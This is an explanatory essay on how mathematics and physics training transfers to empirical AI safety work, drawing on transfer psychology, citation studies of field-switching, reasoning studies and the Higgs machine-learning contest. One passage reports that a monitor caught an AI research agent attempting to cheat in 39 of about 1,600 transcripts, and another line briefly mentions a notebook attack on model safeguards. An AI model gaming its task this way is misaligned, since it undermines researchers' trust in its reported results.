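# How mathematics and physics training transfers to empirical AI safety research

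## What mathematicians and physicists learn, and what AI safety experiments require

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether people misuse them or the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. Part of the field is theoretical and consists of definitions, theorems and arguments about systems that may exist later. Most of the jobs are in the empirical part, where researchers run experiments on existing models to see what they do and how they work. People who trained in mathematics and theoretical physics have gone into both. Their training plainly suits the theoretical part. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends theoretical work to readers with very strong mathematics and experimental work to strong software engineers. It is less obvious how training in mathematics or theoretical physics helps with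 experiments. Psychologists would call this a question of transfer, which means applying knowledge, techniques or habits learned in one field to another.

### Networks and the questions researchers ask about them

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It works in layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or more.

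Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Training starts from random values, runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the network gives probability $p$ to the right answer, a common choice of loss is $-\log p$. A model that guesses blindly between two answers therefore has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, and Perez, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), tells newcomers to make sure that their trained model does better than this. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters lowers the loss fastest, and training takes a small step that way, again and again:

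$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. One can picture the loss as a surface, called the loss landscape, over all possible parameter settings, and training as a walk downhill.

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step moves information between tokens, and then a smaller network processes each token's list separately. The final output is a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed in between are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read and change all of them, but they aren't labeled.

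Interpretability research uses those internal numbers to work out what a trained network computes. For example, Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) includes an exercise for beginners. The student runs a small language model on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. The student then adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text, and has another model rate how happy the new text seems. If the ratings rise, that direction among the activations is related to happiness or at least to happy-sounding text, and the student needs more experiments to tell which.

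An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. 80,000 Hours separates work on whether a model has a dangerous capability from work on whether it would cause harm in practice. A model may be able to deceive but rarely do so, and a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out an ability the model has.

### Pure mathematics: proof and abstraction

A doctorate in pure mathematics normally produces new theorems with proofs. A general claim needs a proof however many examples confirm it, and a single counterexample refutes it. Students learn this standard mostly by working among people who hold it. The topologist William Thurston recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he began graduate school at Berkeley without really understanding what a proof was. He came to understand through seminars, papers and conversations with other students,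 from whom he also learned which facts mathematicians in a field can cite without proof.

Mathematicians also learn to work with abstractions. A group, for example, is any collection of operations that obeys a few rules about combining and undoing them, so a theorem about groups holds for rotations of a cube, shuffles of a deck of cards and addition on a clock face. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) describes abstraction as a way to manage complexity, because a mathematician who stays inside an abstraction boundary has less to keep in mind. As the title suggests, programmers do something similar.

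Mathematicians do more than deduce. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides their research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. It uses "discovery" to mean observing phenomena and proposing conjectures to explain them, which is close to what a laboratory scientist does. The education researcher Leone Burton, whose work *How Disciplinary Norms Influence Mathematicians' Views of Programming in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reviews, likewise found mathematicians' research far more varied and exploratory than their teaching suggests. Thurston held that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. He listed seven ways of thinking about a derivative (as a slope, a speed, a best linear approximation and so on) and remembered the work of reconciling each with the others.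 A mathematician who thinks this way will not be satisfied with a network just because it scores well. But although a trained network stays fixed while it is studied, as mathematical objects do, it lacks their exact definitions.

### Physics: approximation and measurement

Theoretical physicists also work with equations, but they seldom expect an exact answer. They choose a simplified model, solve it, and estimate the error that the simplification introduces. For example, the exact equation for a pendulum contains $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of swing, and physicists replace it with $\theta$. The next term in the series, $\theta^3/6$, estimates the error, which is under 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians but nearly a fifth at one radian, so they know where the approximation fails. At the start of a project, an order-of-magnitude estimate can show that an effect is a thousand times too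 small to matter. Symmetry also saves work, because if a system looks the same after a rotation, any correct answer must respect that. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes how such constraints let physicists reason without tracking every microscopic detail.

Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert processes visible*, asked 11 theoretical physicists to reconstruct a recent project and counted 128 mentions of assumptions. Assumptions that made a model more complicated came mostly at the start, because a new project often began when a theorist noticed a restriction in an earlier model and lifted it. One read a paper on static wormholes and asked what would happen if they rotated. Assumptions that made a model simpler came later, when someone had to do the calculation. A biophysicist treated a cell as a box because she cared only about how structures form inside it.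 Another theorist warned that "You can still do self consistent work if your assumptions are not valid", meaning that the mathematics can be correct even if the result describes nothing real. This warning is important for anyone who carries this style into a new field. The interviewees were nearly all established academics looking back, so the study shows what theorists do but not how much of it they learned from a doctorate.

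Unlike mathematicians and theoretical physicists, experimental physicists design instruments, calibrate them and reduce noise. At LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, they count a signal only if both sites measure it. At particle colliders, as Smidt explains, a result at three standard deviations (99.7 per cent confidence) will turn up by chance somewhere in billions of collisions, so physicists wait for five standard deviations (99.99994 per cent) before they declare a discovery. Of the three kinds of training, experimental physics looks closest to AI experiments in teaching researchers to doubt their own data. It is furthest from them in pace, because a large instrument can take decades to build, while AI methods change within months. Theorists rarely have to repair equipment, whereas machine learning researchers have to fix broken code all the time.

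### A week of safety experiments

Perez recommends testing an idea on a model within hours. The researcher first types 10 to 100 messages into a chat window to see whether the behaviour appears at all, and moves to more involved methods, such as further training of a model, only if simpler ones fail. Experiments run overnight, and in the morning the researcher reads the results, decides what to try next, writes the code and starts the next run. Perez thinks an experiment that takes longer than about 16 hours is almost never worth running, and a sample of 300 to 1,000 examples can often replace the full set. A weekly meeting of half an hour to an hour should feel too short to cover all the results. In judging collaborators, Perez gives 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20 per cent to setting the project's direction.

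Those weights come from one supervisor and exclude interpretability, but the advice for interpretability is similar. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing a series of projects of one to five days each, then working in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda advises anyone who has learned nothing in two hours to try another approach. Working out what is happening may take more than half of a project. Nanda also says that "academic types" often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code. That patience is reasonable in pure mathematics, where referees regularly need several years to check a complex result.

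Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, advise starting an experiment's code in a notebook, a document that mixes short pieces of code with their output. About 50 lines were enough to try out one attack on language models' safeguards. If the idea still looks promising, the team moves the code into a shared codebase, adds tests, has colleagues review it, and often meets daily. The move tends to expose errors, since people run the pieces of a notebook out of order and get results that nobody can reproduce.

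AI agents have since taken over much of this work. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises beginners with 30 hours to leave all the coding to agents and practise research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods, trained models and tested them. On deception, it closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for proposals from six experienced safety researchers, though the comparison favours Claude because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents mostly refined methods that the literature already favoured (on sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals used one published technique), and a monitor found attempts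 to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Weak programming is now less of a handicap for a physicist or mathematician than it was in 2024. Unusual ideas and the ability to spot results that are too good to be true probably matter more, though agents may acquire these strengths too.

### What could transfer

Three different things might come along when a mathematician or physicist changes field, and arguments about transfer often run them together.

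Specific theorems and techniques are the easiest part of this training to trace in safety research, because anyone can read a paper and check whether the network meets a theorem's conditions.

Research methods are ways of setting up an investigation. One is to study a toy model, a network or task small and simple enough to understand completely. Another is to plot results on logarithmic axes. If $y = ax^b$, then $\log y = \log a + b\log x$, so the relation is a straight line that one can extend. Perez gives this tip to all newcomers, so a method with a long history in physics can still be learned from a web page in an afternoon.

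General habits of thought, such as distrust of hidden assumptions or patience with being stuck, are the hardest to attribute to training in mathematics or physics, because able people in every field have some of them.

Psychologists' distinction between near and far transfer helps to rank these. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as carrying skills over between closely related domains, such as algebra and geometry, and far transfer as doing so between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) summarises an old theory by Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth that transfer depends on how many features two domains share. The evidence mostly supports this theory. Gobet and Sala pooled 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of training in working memory, video games, music,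 chess and similar activities. They found near transfer, but the far transfer effect was only 0.12 standard deviations before corrections, and zero after they adjusted for unpublished failures and kept only studies whose control group also did an engaging activity.

How much this says about a doctorate is debatable. The training in those studies was fairly short, and a doctorate takes years. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), had already objected to any single figure for far transfer, on the ground that transfer varies along nine dimensions and that the evidence for it is substantial under some conditions. It also matters what counts as a shared feature. A weight on a damped spring and an electrical circuit look nothing alike, yet they obey

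$$m\ddot{x} + b\dot{x} + kx = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L\ddot{q} + R\dot{q} + q/C = 0,$$

which are the same equation with the letters changed ($x$ is the position of the weight, $q$ the charge in the circuit). Whoever has solved one has solved the other. The theorists whom Verostek and colleagues interviewed went looking for such pairs on purpose; two of them were designing a laser made of mechanical vibrations by analogy with the optical kind. So a physicist's knowledge may travel a long way where a network obeys familiar mathematics. The psychological evidence gives much less support to the idea that physics makes people better at thinking in general.

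### Selection or training

Suppose that physicists do turn out to be unusually good at safety research. Physics programmes choose able applicants, and able people choose physics, so the same people might have done as well after a degree in something else. A difference that arises in this way, from who enters a training and not from what the training does, is a selection effect. Write $Y_1$ for how good a researcher someone becomes with physics training and $Y_0$ for how good the same person becomes without it. The gap that an observer sees between physicists and others is then

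$$\underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{physicist}]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid \text{physicist}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{other}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

where $E$ stands for an average over the group named after the bar. Nobody observes $Y_0$ for a physicist.

The raw gap in ability between trained and untrained people can greatly overstate the effect of training, as research on chess shows. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reports that chess players scored half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive ability. But the one study that compared chess lessons with another engaging activity found an effect of only 0.10 standard deviations. One study is weak evidence, but the many more studies of music lessons found similarly small effects.

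Comparing physicists with others of equal earlier ability does not fully solve this problem. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) show why in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, using data on higher education and intelligence. If two children have the same test score at age ten and only one later goes to university, that one was probably somewhat abler than the score showed, because test scores contain error. The usual analysis attributes this hidden difference to university. It estimates a gain of about one IQ point per year of higher education, which fell to 0.4 points after Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this error and for a crude test of adult ability. Matching physicists and programmers on their grades would leave a similar bias.

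Better evidence would come from cases where something close to chance decides which subject people study. Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad (2016), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, used Norway's central admissions system to study effects on earnings. Applicants just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but end up studying different subjects. The system also records each applicant's next choice, so physics can be compared with a specific alternative. Someone could follow the same kind of applicants into AI research, but few would enter the field, since 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people in total were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022. The design is also better suited to measuring the effect of a first degree than that of a doctorate.

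An easier test is to check where the advantage appears. If selection explains it, physicists should do well whether or not a problem resembles physics. If the training matters, their advantage should be larger on problems that share mathematics with something they studied. Individual pieces of research can also help, because when a proof or an experiment depends on a theorem that few computer scientists learn, talent alone does not explain how the researcher came to use it. The result still needs to be compared with what an equally able person who did not know the theorem would have found, and a collection of successes leaves out the imported theorems that led nowhere.

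## What studies of careers, citations and reasoning show about changing fields

According to APS News' *AIP report* (2025), almost 1 in 5 people who earned a physics doctorate in the United States and entered the workforce in 2024 were developing AI, compared with 1 in 12 of those who left with a bachelor's degree. The figures come from a yearly survey by the American Institute of Physics, a federation of physics societies. *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025) distinguishes developing or training AI models from routinely using existing AI tools at work, which 40 per cent of the new doctorate holders did.

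The 1 in 5 figure comes from only 263 respondents with doctorates, so sampling error alone is about five percentage points in either direction. "Developing AI" also covers a postdoc who builds large models to estimate the distances to galaxies, and who has arguably not left physics. So fewer than 1 in 5 changed field, and fewer still went into safety research.

### Earlier moves, into finance and data science

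From the 1980s, Wall Street banks hired physicists to price options, which are contracts that let the holder buy or sell a share later at an agreed price. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published the standard equation for the value $V$ of an option in 1973:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2 \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial S^2} + rS\frac{\partial V}{\partial S} - rV = 0$$

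Here $S$ is the share price, $\sigma$ measures how much it fluctuates and $r$ is the interest rate. A change of variables turns this into the equation for heat spreading along a rod, which physicists learn to solve. That is near transfer, as with the spring and the circuit. The equation also assumes that prices move in many small independent steps with a constant $\sigma$. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, which should essentially never happen if that assumption holds. The physicists had solved the equation correctly, but it didn't describe the market as well as they needed.

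Physicists moved into data science later. According to the Institute of Physics (IOP), the professional body for physicists in Britain and Ireland, 13 per cent of American physics PhDs went into data science jobs in 2016–2020 and 21 per cent in 2020–2022. In Britain, about 22 per cent of working physics and astronomy graduates from 2019 were in information and communication industries, compared with 15 per cent of mathematics graduates and 6 per cent of chemistry graduates. The IOP's consultation of its members also found that physicists know machine learning mainly as users and lack software engineering skills.

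A theorist who left quantum field theory in 2014, after eleven years as a student and postdoc, has described what was useful in later jobs at a bank and then a large technology company. The most concrete example is experience with big simulations. Physicists who simulate quarks on a grid learn to run long computations across many machines, save the state so that a run can restart, and tell whether the numbers are converging. Training a large neural network requires the same skills. The physics itself was useless, and the theorist never calculated a Feynman diagram at work. Learning to explain results to non-specialists in a few lines took eighteen months, and mastering it took another eighteen. For the first year, quarterly improvements to a product felt too small to count as work, because the theorist was used to spending a year on one physics problem.

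The theorist also sees ideas from field theory in neural network design and causal inference. These parallels are weaker evidence than the simulations, because someone who has mastered two subjects can find parallels between them whether or not knowing the first helped them learn the second.

### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens on average, across most of science, when researchers change direction. Personal accounts of career changes are less representative because they usually come from people who succeeded.

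They start from the journals that a paper cites, and compare them with the journals that the same author cited over the previous three years. Each set of citation counts forms a vector $r$ with one entry per journal, and the size of the pivot is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{past}}}{\lVert r_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{past}} \rVert}$$

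Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite *Physical Review Letters* 40 times and the *Journal of High Energy Physics* 30 times, and the next paper cites *Physical Review Letters* 30 times and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 40 times. Only *Physical Review Letters* appears in both sets, so the dot product of the two citation vectors is 40 × 30 = 1,200. Both vectors have length 50, so the pivot is 1 − 1,200/2,500 = 0.52. The pivot is 0 if an author keeps citing the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the author cites none of the old journals. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivots.

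Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 per cent of those with the smallest pivots from earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. When a scientist enters a new broad field (one of 22, so moving from physics to computing would count), the average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate that rise with a roughly 40 per cent lower chance of a hit.

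Part of this gap is a selection effect. Hill and colleagues estimated how much by comparing each author's papers with other papers by the same author. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, a pivot of 1 was associated with a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower than a pivot of 0 across all papers, and 4.1 points lower within the same author's work. In a sample from 2010 alone, the gaps were 7.8 and 5.3 points. Differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't therefore account for about a third to nearly half of the raw penalty, and the rest is associated with the pivot itself.

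Some of the remainder could be due to reputation, because people in the new field don't know the newcomer and don't cite strangers much. When Hill and colleagues compared only papers by one author in one journal, the penalty fell from 4.1 points to 3.1. This test is rough, since a journal's readers may still recognise some of its authors and not others. Two other results are hard to explain by citing habits. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, almost all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. Patents show the same pattern on a measure of value that doesn't depend on citations. Judging by the change in a company's share price on the day it receives a patent, investors value patents less if the inventors have moved further from their previous work.

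Physicists entering AI have reason to doubt that the average pivot penalty applies to them, because pivot size measures a change in what an author reads and cites, and a person can change subject while keeping the same methods. Hill and colleagues' example of a very large pivot, at 0.95, is a researcher who published on forecasting the spread of COVID-19 in 2020. The researcher's earlier papers dealt with the concentration of crime, viral processes on networks and "self-exciting" models of urban crime, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Infections follow the same pattern, so this author may well have kept the mathematics and changed only the application. A physicist who applies a familiar theorem to a neural network would also score near 1, as would one who takes up AI with no relevant technique, and the average penalty does not distinguish between them.

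The other reason is that the databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so a machine learning researcher who never changes subject can appear to pivot every year. Only 10 of 153 fields did not show the penalty, and the three largest of those were small branches of computing. Hill and colleagues suspect that the way proceedings are counted explains these exceptions, though the bigger branches of computer science did show the usual penalty.

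### Scientists who had to move

Researchers usually choose when to change direction, and they may do it because their old project has stalled. The stalled project rather than the change might then explain the weaker papers. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists to change direction.

One such event is a retraction, which gives scientists who were building on the withdrawn paper a reason to change topics, although they did nothing wrong themselves. Hill and colleagues compared 164,988 authors who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction with 162,793 similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, relative to the comparison group. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, and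 presumably depended on it more, pivots grew by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

This is good evidence that retractions send people in new directions and that their work then has less impact, but weaker evidence on the size of the penalty. If the whole fall in hits came from the change of direction, a full pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by about 19 percentage points, more than four times the within-author estimate from ordinary papers. Forced moves may be that much worse than chosen ones, but a retraction can also damage a scientist's work in other ways, such as by making readers distrust the whole topic. A smaller version of the design, with 843 psychologists who had built on findings that failed to replicate, points the same way, though the calculation there gives a loss of 112 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate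 is very imprecise, and something other than the change of direction may also have hurt these authors.

COVID-19 gave scientists a reason to enter a new field rather than leave their old one. Papers from 2020 had not had much time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. They compared authors who wrote about the disease with similar authors who did not, and also compared individual scientists' COVID-19 papers with their other papers from that year. Larger pivots were again associated with lower scores on this measure.

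Working with others did not remove the penalty. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more co-authors than was normal for their field, and more of those co-authors had not worked together before. Larger teams and new collaborators were both associated with higher impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still did worse, with or without grant funding. The common advice that a physicist should team up with an experienced machine learning researcher is probably still good, because such teams do better overall, but teaming up shouldn't be expected to remove the penalty for being new to the field.

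### Whether the penalty applies to a young field

If newcomers suffer because insiders have accumulated expertise, the penalty should be smaller in a field where insiders have had only a few years to build it. COVID-19 is a partial test, since nobody had studied the disease before it appeared. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5 per cent of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5 per cent among other papers from 2020. The difference is in the expected direction, though some of it is noise because many fields produced few papers on the disease.

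The penalty didn't vanish, though, and Hill and colleagues' example of a small pivot suggests why. The researcher's COVID-19 paper, on isolating the virus in cells, had a pivot score of 0.18. Their earlier papers dealt with a related coronavirus in camels and with viruses from bats, so they already had expertise that the new disease called for. Similarly, AI safety is a young field, but people have been training neural networks for decades, and someone who has spent five years debugging language models has more of the expertise a safety experiment needs than a string theorist does. A physicist's disadvantage is probably smallest on questions where no existing group has closely relevant experience, and largest where the difficulty lies in getting a big model to train properly.

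Citations are also an incomplete measure of a work's value. Harry Miley, who works on detecting nuclear explosions at an American national laboratory, told *Physics Today* that one dark matter paper from over ten years earlier "drove my citations wild", but Miley thinks the detection work is more valuable to society. Citation counts would similarly understate the value of a safety technique that every AI company used but nobody wrote about. A field may also benefit from outsiders even if most of them do worse by joining it. Physicists who moved into biology helped found molecular biology, but on average those who tried biology may have fared poorly.

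The reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but thought that Hill and colleagues had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also questioned using journals in place of fields, but the penalty remains when Hill and colleagues classify references by 154 fields. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards might also explain the penalty, but the results are similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years. These counts still follow only individual papers, though, and a physicist's first AI paper might do badly while the tenth does very well.

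### The longer run

*The impact of switching research fields* (Berkowitz, 2021) describes a study that seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Tao Jia and colleagues took 300,000 papers from the *Physical Review* journals between 1975 and 2010, each labelled with topic codes such as "quantum fluids and solids". They compared the topics of early and late papers by more than 14,000 physicists. Among those who had changed topic, citations to later work improved more for those who had moved further. The number of papers they wrote per year made no clear difference.

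The two results can both be right. Hill and colleagues compare a paper with its author's work from the previous three years, so they measure people while they are changing fields. Jia and colleagues compare the beginning of a career with its end, by which time those who changed fields have settled in. Andrew Sornborger, for example, "struggled to publish" after moving from a postdoc in theoretical physics to computational neuroscience, then did much better after joining a national laboratory.

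The more encouraging study has the weaker design. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, it includes only people who kept publishing after the change, so it omits physicists who switched, failed and left research. It also counts only papers in physics journals, so it would miss someone who went into machine learning and published at its conferences. The result is some evidence about moving between areas of physics, such as from plasmas to superconductors, but little about moving to AI.

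People who change field before their doctorate may escape most of the penalty. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed all 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject. After adjustment for grades, test scores and other characteristics, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15 per cent, about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Those who changed subject and enrolled took longer to finish. At any given time, their graduation rate was about 11 per cent lower than that of students who had stayed in their subject, but they published about as much and received about as many citations. They also had no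 clear advantage among the highest performers, which counts against the idea that outsiders fail more often but have greater successes.

Two details limit what these findings imply for physicists who move into AI. Among the largest pivots, the most common move was from physics to astronomy, which most physicists would hardly consider a change of field. Also, if admissions committees ask more of outsiders, those they admit may be more able than their classmates in ways the data don't record, and equal output would then hide a disadvantage of changing fields.

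Still, Hill and colleagues found a penalty even among authors in their first three years of publishing, so being early in a career is evidently not enough to avoid it. Xiang and colleagues' students also had several years of supervised training in the new subject, and changing fields seems to have taken them extra time without lowering the quality of their work. A physicist who goes straight from a doctorate into AI safety skips that training, though a supervisor or collaborator in the new field might replace some of it. In admissions, a letter of recommendation from someone in the target field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, but this estimate was not statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure.

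### Whether a degree changes how people reason

None of these studies shows what physics training does to a person's thinking. Psychologists have come closer to measuring this by testing the same students at the start of a course and again later. If students in one subject improve and students in another don't, initial ability cannot fully explain the difference in their later scores.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They expected psychology and medicine to teach statistical thinking because both deal with uncertain effects and complicated causes. They expected chemistry to teach little of it because a chemical reaction under given conditions nearly always goes the same way. They compared first-year students with third-year students, then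 retested the first-years two years later.

The questions were mostly about everyday life. In one, students had to say why the best batter in baseball typically has an average of about .450 after two weeks, though nobody has ever finished a season that high. The right answer is that a high average over a few games may be luck. In another, a mayor defends a police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12 per cent, and students had to pick the fact that most weakens this defence. The right answer is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby.

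Over two years, the 24 retested psychology students improved by about 1.1 standard deviations of their individual gains, a large effect. The 87 medical students improved by about 0.3. The 77 law students and 18 chemistry students showed no reliable improvement. Practice doesn't explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who took the test twice in six weeks did no better the second time. Psychology, medical and law students also improved at reasoning about "if … then" rules, but chemistry students did not.

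Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison of first-years and third-years at UCLA. Psychology students as a group improved less there than at Michigan, so the researchers split them into social science branches, such as social and clinical psychology, and natural science branches, such as the study of the brain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for admission scores.

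| UCLA students, first year → third year | Statistics and comparisons | "If … then" rules | Verbal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social science branches | 40.5 → 64.2 | 32.7 → 51.6 | 51.2 → 55.6 |
| Psychology, natural science branches | 47.4 → 36.1 | 53.3 → 36.1 | 42.4 → 45.7 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 → 33.8 | 39.3 → 31.3 | 50.4 → 51.1 |

The middle row comes from eight first-years and nine third-years, so its apparent declines are very weak evidence. Lehman and colleagues also made the split only after seeing that the overall effect was weak. The chemists' lack of progress is better supported because it appeared at both universities, though those groups were small too.

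Lehman and colleagues did not test physicists. A theoretical physicist's training looks more like a chemist's, with exact laws and few control groups. If that is right, theorists who enter AI safety may need to learn the habit that the police chief question tests. For example, a researcher might find that part of a network is active whenever the model lies. The lies may also have been longer than the honest answers, so the researcher needs to think of checking whether the activity reflects length instead.

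In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers (roughly, that large samples are more reliable than small ones) in short laboratory sessions. Participants then used statistical reasoning more often and better, even on kinds of problem the training had not covered. This result is more encouraging than those from studies of chess and memory training, probably because the rule applies directly to the new problems.

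### Mathematics and logic

People have claimed since Plato that mathematics makes students more logical. Teaching logic directly has had poor results. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which 40 hours of instruction in conditional logic produced no significant improvement on four puzzles about "if … then" rules. The results for mathematics courses are somewhat better. Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed American undergraduates for four years and found that, among natural science students, those who took more mathematics courses improved more at conditional reasoning. But the test had only four conditional reasoning questions, and students who choose extra mathematics might have improved faster anyway.

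Attridge and Inglis ran a more careful test. They followed English pupils aged about 16 through the first year of A-levels, the courses that pupils take before university. Of those who completed both tests, 44 were taking mathematics and 38 were taking English literature without mathematics. Each test had 32 questions about abstract rules, such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7". Four conclusions tempt people:

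- There is a T, so there is a 7. This is valid, and almost everyone accepts it.
- There is no T, so there is no 7. This is invalid, because the rule does not cover cards without a T, but about 55 per cent of people accept it.
- There is a 7, so there is a T. This is invalid too, and about 75 per cent accept it.
- There is no 7, so there is no T. This is valid, and only about 60 per cent accept it.

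The mathematics pupils improved more at conditional reasoning than the literature pupils, even though their course taught no logic. Attridge and Inglis checked 929 examination questions and found an explicit "if … then" sentence in only one. The mathematics pupils moved towards treating "if P then Q" as irrelevant when P is false, which falls short of the logician's reading. Someone who reads the rule this way correctly rejects the fallacies of denying the antecedent and affirming the consequent, but has no immediate reason to infer "not P" from "not Q". That inference is valid, and mathematicians use it whenever they prove a statement by its contrapositive.

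The mathematics pupils had also started well ahead, by about 0.8 standard deviations on a test of abstract pattern reasoning. Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this, but pupils who choose mathematics could still have been improving faster for other reasons. About a third of the original 124 pupils dropped out of the study. Scores on the pattern test rose only slightly and by similar amounts in both groups, so the course did not seem to make pupils cleverer in general, and any effect it had was on a fairly specific skill.

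That skill may also stop improving early. Attridge and Inglis cite earlier work by Inglis and Simpson, who found that mathematics undergraduates did better on the same kind of test than other students of equal intelligence when they arrived at university, but did not improve during their first year. None of these studies followed anyone through a doctorate in mathematics. Spending years on proofs probably affects students' logic, but AI experiments rarely fail because a researcher misunderstood an "if … then" statement.

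### The Higgs competition

In 2014 physicists and computer scientists ran a public contest that set knowledge of physics against skill in machine learning. The physicists worked on ATLAS, one of the two CERN experiments that had discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Entrants received 250,000 simulated particle collisions, each described by 30 numbers and labelled as containing a Higgs boson or not, and had to identify the Higgs collisions in a new, unlabelled set. The score was close to $s/\sqrt{b}$, where $s$ is the expected number of real Higgs collisions in the selection and $b$ is the expected number of other collisions in it. This is roughly the statistical significance, in standard deviations, that the signal would have in a real experiment.

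The contest drew 1,785 teams. Gábor Melis, a software developer from Hungary, won with an average of the predictions of 70 neural networks. He put much of his effort into checking the networks on data held back from training, because the score depended heavily on a small number of collisions and a lucky result is easy to mistake for a better method. Tianqi Chen and Tong He won a special prize for XGBoost, a fast program for combining many decision trees, which physicists then adopted. A team led by Luboš Motl, a former string theorist, also finished in the top ten.

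So people with machine learning skills and little physics could beat physicists on a physics problem. But physicists had written the simulation and chosen the score. They had also calculated 13 of the 30 numbers from the raw measurements, including an estimate of the mass of the decayed particle, so every entrant used a good deal of physics without having to know it.

Physicists entering AI safety are outsiders, and the contest suggests that outsiders are more likely to do well quickly when insiders have already reduced the problem to a fixed dataset and a score that everyone accepts. Some safety problems come in that form, but much of interpretability has no agreed score.

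## How physicists measured scaling laws in language models

Language models have a widely accepted score, the loss. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked out formulas for how the loss depends on the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. These formulas are called scaling laws, and AI companies use them to decide how large a model to build before paying for it. The laws became famous, but the team's main practical advice turned out to be wrong.

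Jared Kaplan has a Harvard doctorate in high energy physics and spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. To isolate the effect of size, they gave every model plenty of text and trained it until the loss had nearly stopped falling. On logarithmic axes the results lay close to a straight line, which means that loss follows a power law:

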